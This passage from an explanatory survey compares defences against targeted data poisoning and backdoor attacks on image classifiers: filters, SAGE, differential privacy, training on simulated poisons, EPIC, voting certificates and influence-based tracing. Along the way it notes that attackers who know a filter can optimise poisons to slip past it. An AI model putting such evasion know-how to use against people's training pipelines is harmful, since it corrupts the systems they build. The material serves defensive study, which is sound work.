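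Gradient-matching poisons need not be near the target, and filters find few of them. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 and removed the images that looked most unusual. The first 500 removed included 248 poisons, and the first 1,000 included 467. Removing 500 and 1,000 images matches removing 10% and 20% of a single class. If all the poisons were in that class, they would make up 40% of it, and removing the same numbers of its images at random would have caught about 200 and 400. In the *SAGE* tests, Deep k-NN found an average of only 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons.

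The attack's success nevertheless fell by more than one would expect from these counts. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, report that at $\varepsilon=8$ spectral signatures lowered it from 45% to 10% and reduced accuracy by 2 points, while activation clustering lowered it to 11% and reduced accuracy by 4 points. *SAGE* reports that Deep k-NN lowered attack success from 75–100% to 5–10%.

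Filtering may not explain all of that second fall. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images, but accuracy dropped from about 95% to 90%. Losing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the researchers probably trained the filtered networks differently from the undefended ones. That difference could also have weakened the attack. The other from-scratch results on CIFAR-10 in that comparison are uncertain for the same reason.

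An attacker who knows which filter the victim uses can optimise poisons to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this on linear classifiers with five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The filters stopped every existing attack tested. But adding 3% poisoned data optimised to pass the filters raised a support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and the attacker knew the clean training data and the test set, so the figures do not carry over to targeted attacks on deep networks. They do show that stopping older attacks is weak evidence that a filter is secure.

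### Comparing the data with a few verified examples

The filters above work without confirmed examples of poisons. SAGE instead assumes that an expert has verified a few training images, some as clean and some as poisoned, and it removes training images that resemble the poisoned ones. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set $G$ contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

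With so few examples, a trained classifier would overfit. SAGE instead trains a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and fits nothing to the verified images. During this training, the extractor has to predict the labels of some images purely from their similarity to others, which is the same task it will perform as a detector. For each image $i$ in the poisoned dataset, the defender then calculates

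$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant $\tau$ determines how much the closest matches dominate. The defender removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose that $\tau=10$ and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Each poison counts $e^{3}\approx20$ times as much as a clean image, so the score is $40/60\approx0.67$ and the defender removes the image. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.6, each poison would count only 2.7 times as much as a clean image, so the score would be 0.21 and the defender would keep the image.

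On CIFAR-10, *SAGE* found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisons for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It removed 1.5–2% of the training set, and between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. Afterwards, none of the feature collision or Bullseye Polytope attacks succeeded, and at most 5% of the gradient-matching attacks did. The defence lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points with a frozen extractor and by about 5 points with training from scratch, though there is doubt about how the networks trained from scratch were trained.

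SAGE was less effective in other tests. On TinyImageNet, it found about half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, and successful attacks fell from six out of 20 to two, which could be partly chance. Among the backdoors, it reduced the success of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but the three attacks that optimise only the choice of images still succeeded on 27–46% of test images.

The defender also has to find the first two poisons. At a budget of 1%, someone who checked randomly chosen images and recognised every poison would need to check about 200 on average. But *SAGE* cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons whose labels were correct. At that rate, the average rises to more than 1,400, so the defender would need a better way to verify poisons than looking at the images. *SAGE* also leaves testing against an attacker who knows about the defence to future work.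 It suggests that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would make them somewhat less effective.

### Limiting the effect of each example

A small number of poisons can work only if each has a large effect on the weights. Differentially private training limits that effect. At each step, the victim shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but it also obscures useful information that the clean examples provide.

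In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues found that enough noise to push gradient matching's success below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. The poisons made up 1% of the data, with $\varepsilon=16$. In one test by Yang and colleagues, with $\varepsilon=8$ and 200 epochs of training, accuracy fell less, from 95% to 81%, while success fell from 45% to 2%.

The defence did worse when the feature extractor was frozen and only the last layer was trained. Against Bullseye Polytope, the highest noise level that Geiping and colleagues tried lowered accuracy from 92% to 70%, but the attack still succeeded in 85% of trials. They point out that a defence has less control over the model in this setting.

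### Training on simulated poisons

Adversarial training is a standard defence against inputs altered at test time: the developer generates such inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Geiping and colleagues adapted it to poisoning. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so they simulate attacks on randomly chosen training images. For each batch, they do the following:

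1. Split the batch at random into images that will serve as poisons and images that will serve as targets.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Run five steps of gradient matching to perturb the poisons so that they push the current network towards the wrong label.
4. Train the network on the perturbed poisons and the targets together, all with their original labels.

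A few steps are enough because the defender can use the exact network in its current state instead of a surrogate.

Training this way seems to change which class the network assigns to the poisons. Bullseye Polytope poisons normally cause the network to put the target in their class. The defended network instead put the poisons that remained close to the target in the target's true class, as if they were mislabelled images of it.

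The table shows results when 75% of each batch was poisons. Where possible, the attacker prepared for the defence by training the surrogate with it.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers, fine-tuning | 80% | 0% |
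| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% |

Each result comes from about 20 trials, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. In these tests the defence simulated the same type of attack it faced. Simulating gradient matching also worked against the other attacks, whose success rates were between 0% and 10%.

Against gradient matching, the defence reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Using fewer simulated poisons preserves more accuracy but gives weaker protection. In a test against Bullseye Polytope with a frozen feature extractor, simulated poisons made up a quarter of each batch. Accuracy was within one percentage point of the undefended network's, but the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

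Some of the protection carries over to people who build on the defended network. When a victim froze the network's feature extractor and trained a new last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. A developer who publishes a network could therefore do the compute-intensive training once and give some protection to everyone who downloads it.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

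Yang and colleagues start by observing that most gradient-matching poisons do nothing. They tested different subsets of 500 poisons against a network trained from scratch and found that about 8% of them, or 40 images, made the attack succeed. When the feature extractor was frozen, about 90% of Bullseye Polytope poisons contributed to the attack's success. Their explanation is that few images can match the target's gradient in every layer within the perturbation bound, while matching the last layer alone is much easier.

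The EPIC defence looks for training examples with isolated gradients. During training, each effective poison's gradient gradually moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. The poisons start from different images, so their gradients follow different paths and do not form a group.

After some ordinary training, EPIC selects representative examples, called medoids, from each class so that every example's gradient is close to a medoid's. It then assigns each example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid with no other example assigned to it. For instance, if seven images have gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0, the best three medoids are 1.1, 2.1 and 6.0. The first two each represent three images, but the third represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. The defender repeats this every few epochs. To save time, EPIC compares gradients only at the input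 to the last layer.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with other defences on the same 100 sets of gradient-matching poisons, with a budget of 1% and $\varepsilon=8$:

| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
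| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| Differential privacy | 2% | 70.3% | 2% | 80.7% |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 1% | 90.7% | not tested | not tested |
| EPIC, medoids 10% of the data | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

EPIC and simulated poisons gave similar protection and similar accuracy, but 40 epochs of training took 22 minutes with EPIC and about two hours with simulated poisons. EPIC also lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79% to 12%, but it reduced accuracy by 6 points.

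EPIC looks less effective in the *SAGE* tests. When the victim trained from scratch, EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set but caught only about 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Discarding 40% at random would have caught about 200. The attack's success still fell to 5–10%. This could happen if EPIC caught the few poisons that mattered, but nobody checked which ones it caught. For Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues report that EPIC cut success from 40% to 0% in ten trials, but *SAGE* reports 30% success both with and without EPIC in 20 trials.

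Yang and colleagues mostly used poisons that the attacks' developers had already published, so the attacks in this comparison were not designed to evade any of the defences. They argue that making effective poisons whose gradients stay close together would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but they did not test such an attack.

### Guarantees from voting

A certificate is a proof that no change to the training data below a certain size could alter a given prediction, whatever the attacker knows, so it covers attackers that nobody has tested. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by splitting the training set into $k$ parts, training a separate network on each and combining their predictions by vote. A fixed rule based on each image's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, assigns it to a part. Adding or deleting one example therefore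 changes only one part, and at most one vote.

Suppose ten networks vote on an image, with eight votes for "frog" and two for "ship". Each added or deleted example can at worst turn one frog vote into a ship vote. After three such changes the vote is 5–5, and a fixed tie-breaking rule favours "frog", which comes first in the list of classes. The fourth could change the result. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction is safe against

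$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, where the extra 1 accounts for rival classes that would win a tie. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it deletes the original and adds a new image that may land in another part. The three changes in the example therefore cover only one altered image.

With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine changes, or four altered images. Gradient matching typically alters 500 images. The ensemble's accuracy was only 70%, because each network learned from about 1,000 images. With 250 networks, accuracy fell to 56% and the certificate to five changes. On the much easier MNIST digits, 3,000 networks gave a certificate of 509 changes at 93% accuracy. A variant that defends only against changed labels tolerated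 392 of them on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy, but it offers no guarantee against clean-label poisons.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used up to 16 networks on a version with smaller images. Even a unanimous vote of 16 can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the training set, or four altered images, while the gradient-matching attack on ImageNet altered about 640. Training time is less of an obstacle, because making each network narrower cut the total from 5.3 hours for a single model to 2.9 hours for all 16. Classifying the test images, however, took six to eight times as long.

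A certificate gives a minimum number of poisons needed to change a prediction, so an attack that uses more might still fail. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but that prediction may be wrong. It helps against a backdoor only if the trigger would not have changed the prediction of an ensemble trained on clean data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised the certified numbers somewhat by using each example in several networks in a structured way. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Large improvements would then have to come from networks that need fewer examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead certifies the training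 run itself, and its developers suggest combining this with voting.

### Tracing a bad prediction back to its poisons

A victim may discover an attack only when the deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, such as passing the attacker's suitcase. They can then try to find the training examples responsible and remove their effect, a step called unlearning. *Delta-Influence* (2024) found that even recent versions of influence functions, which seem the natural tool for this search, failed to identify poisons accurately in deep networks.

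The published version of *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in influence scores, rather than the scores themselves, to find poisons. The defender needs one affected test example and no knowledge of the attack. They apply transformations that break the link between the poisons and that example but hardly affect clean data, then recompute the scores. The poisons' scores drop sharply, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. For instance, if one image's score falls from 10 to 9 and another's from 6 to 0.5, ranking by score would make the first image the main suspect, but the larger drop points to the second.

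Optimised poisons often depend on details of the target, which is why mirroring the target image was enough to defeat most feature-collision attacks.

The defender then removes the suspected images and retrains, or uses a cheaper unlearning method. Li and colleagues tested three attacks on image models with three datasets, and compared their method with five other ways of detecting poisons. Their method gave the best unlearning in every setting, and they report that retraining without the images it identified effectively eliminated the poisoning.

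Tracing can begin only after someone notices a wrong prediction, and a targeted attack may produce just one. A defender with trusted data can train a clean model on it and use the difficulty measures in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* to decide which inputs to monitor.
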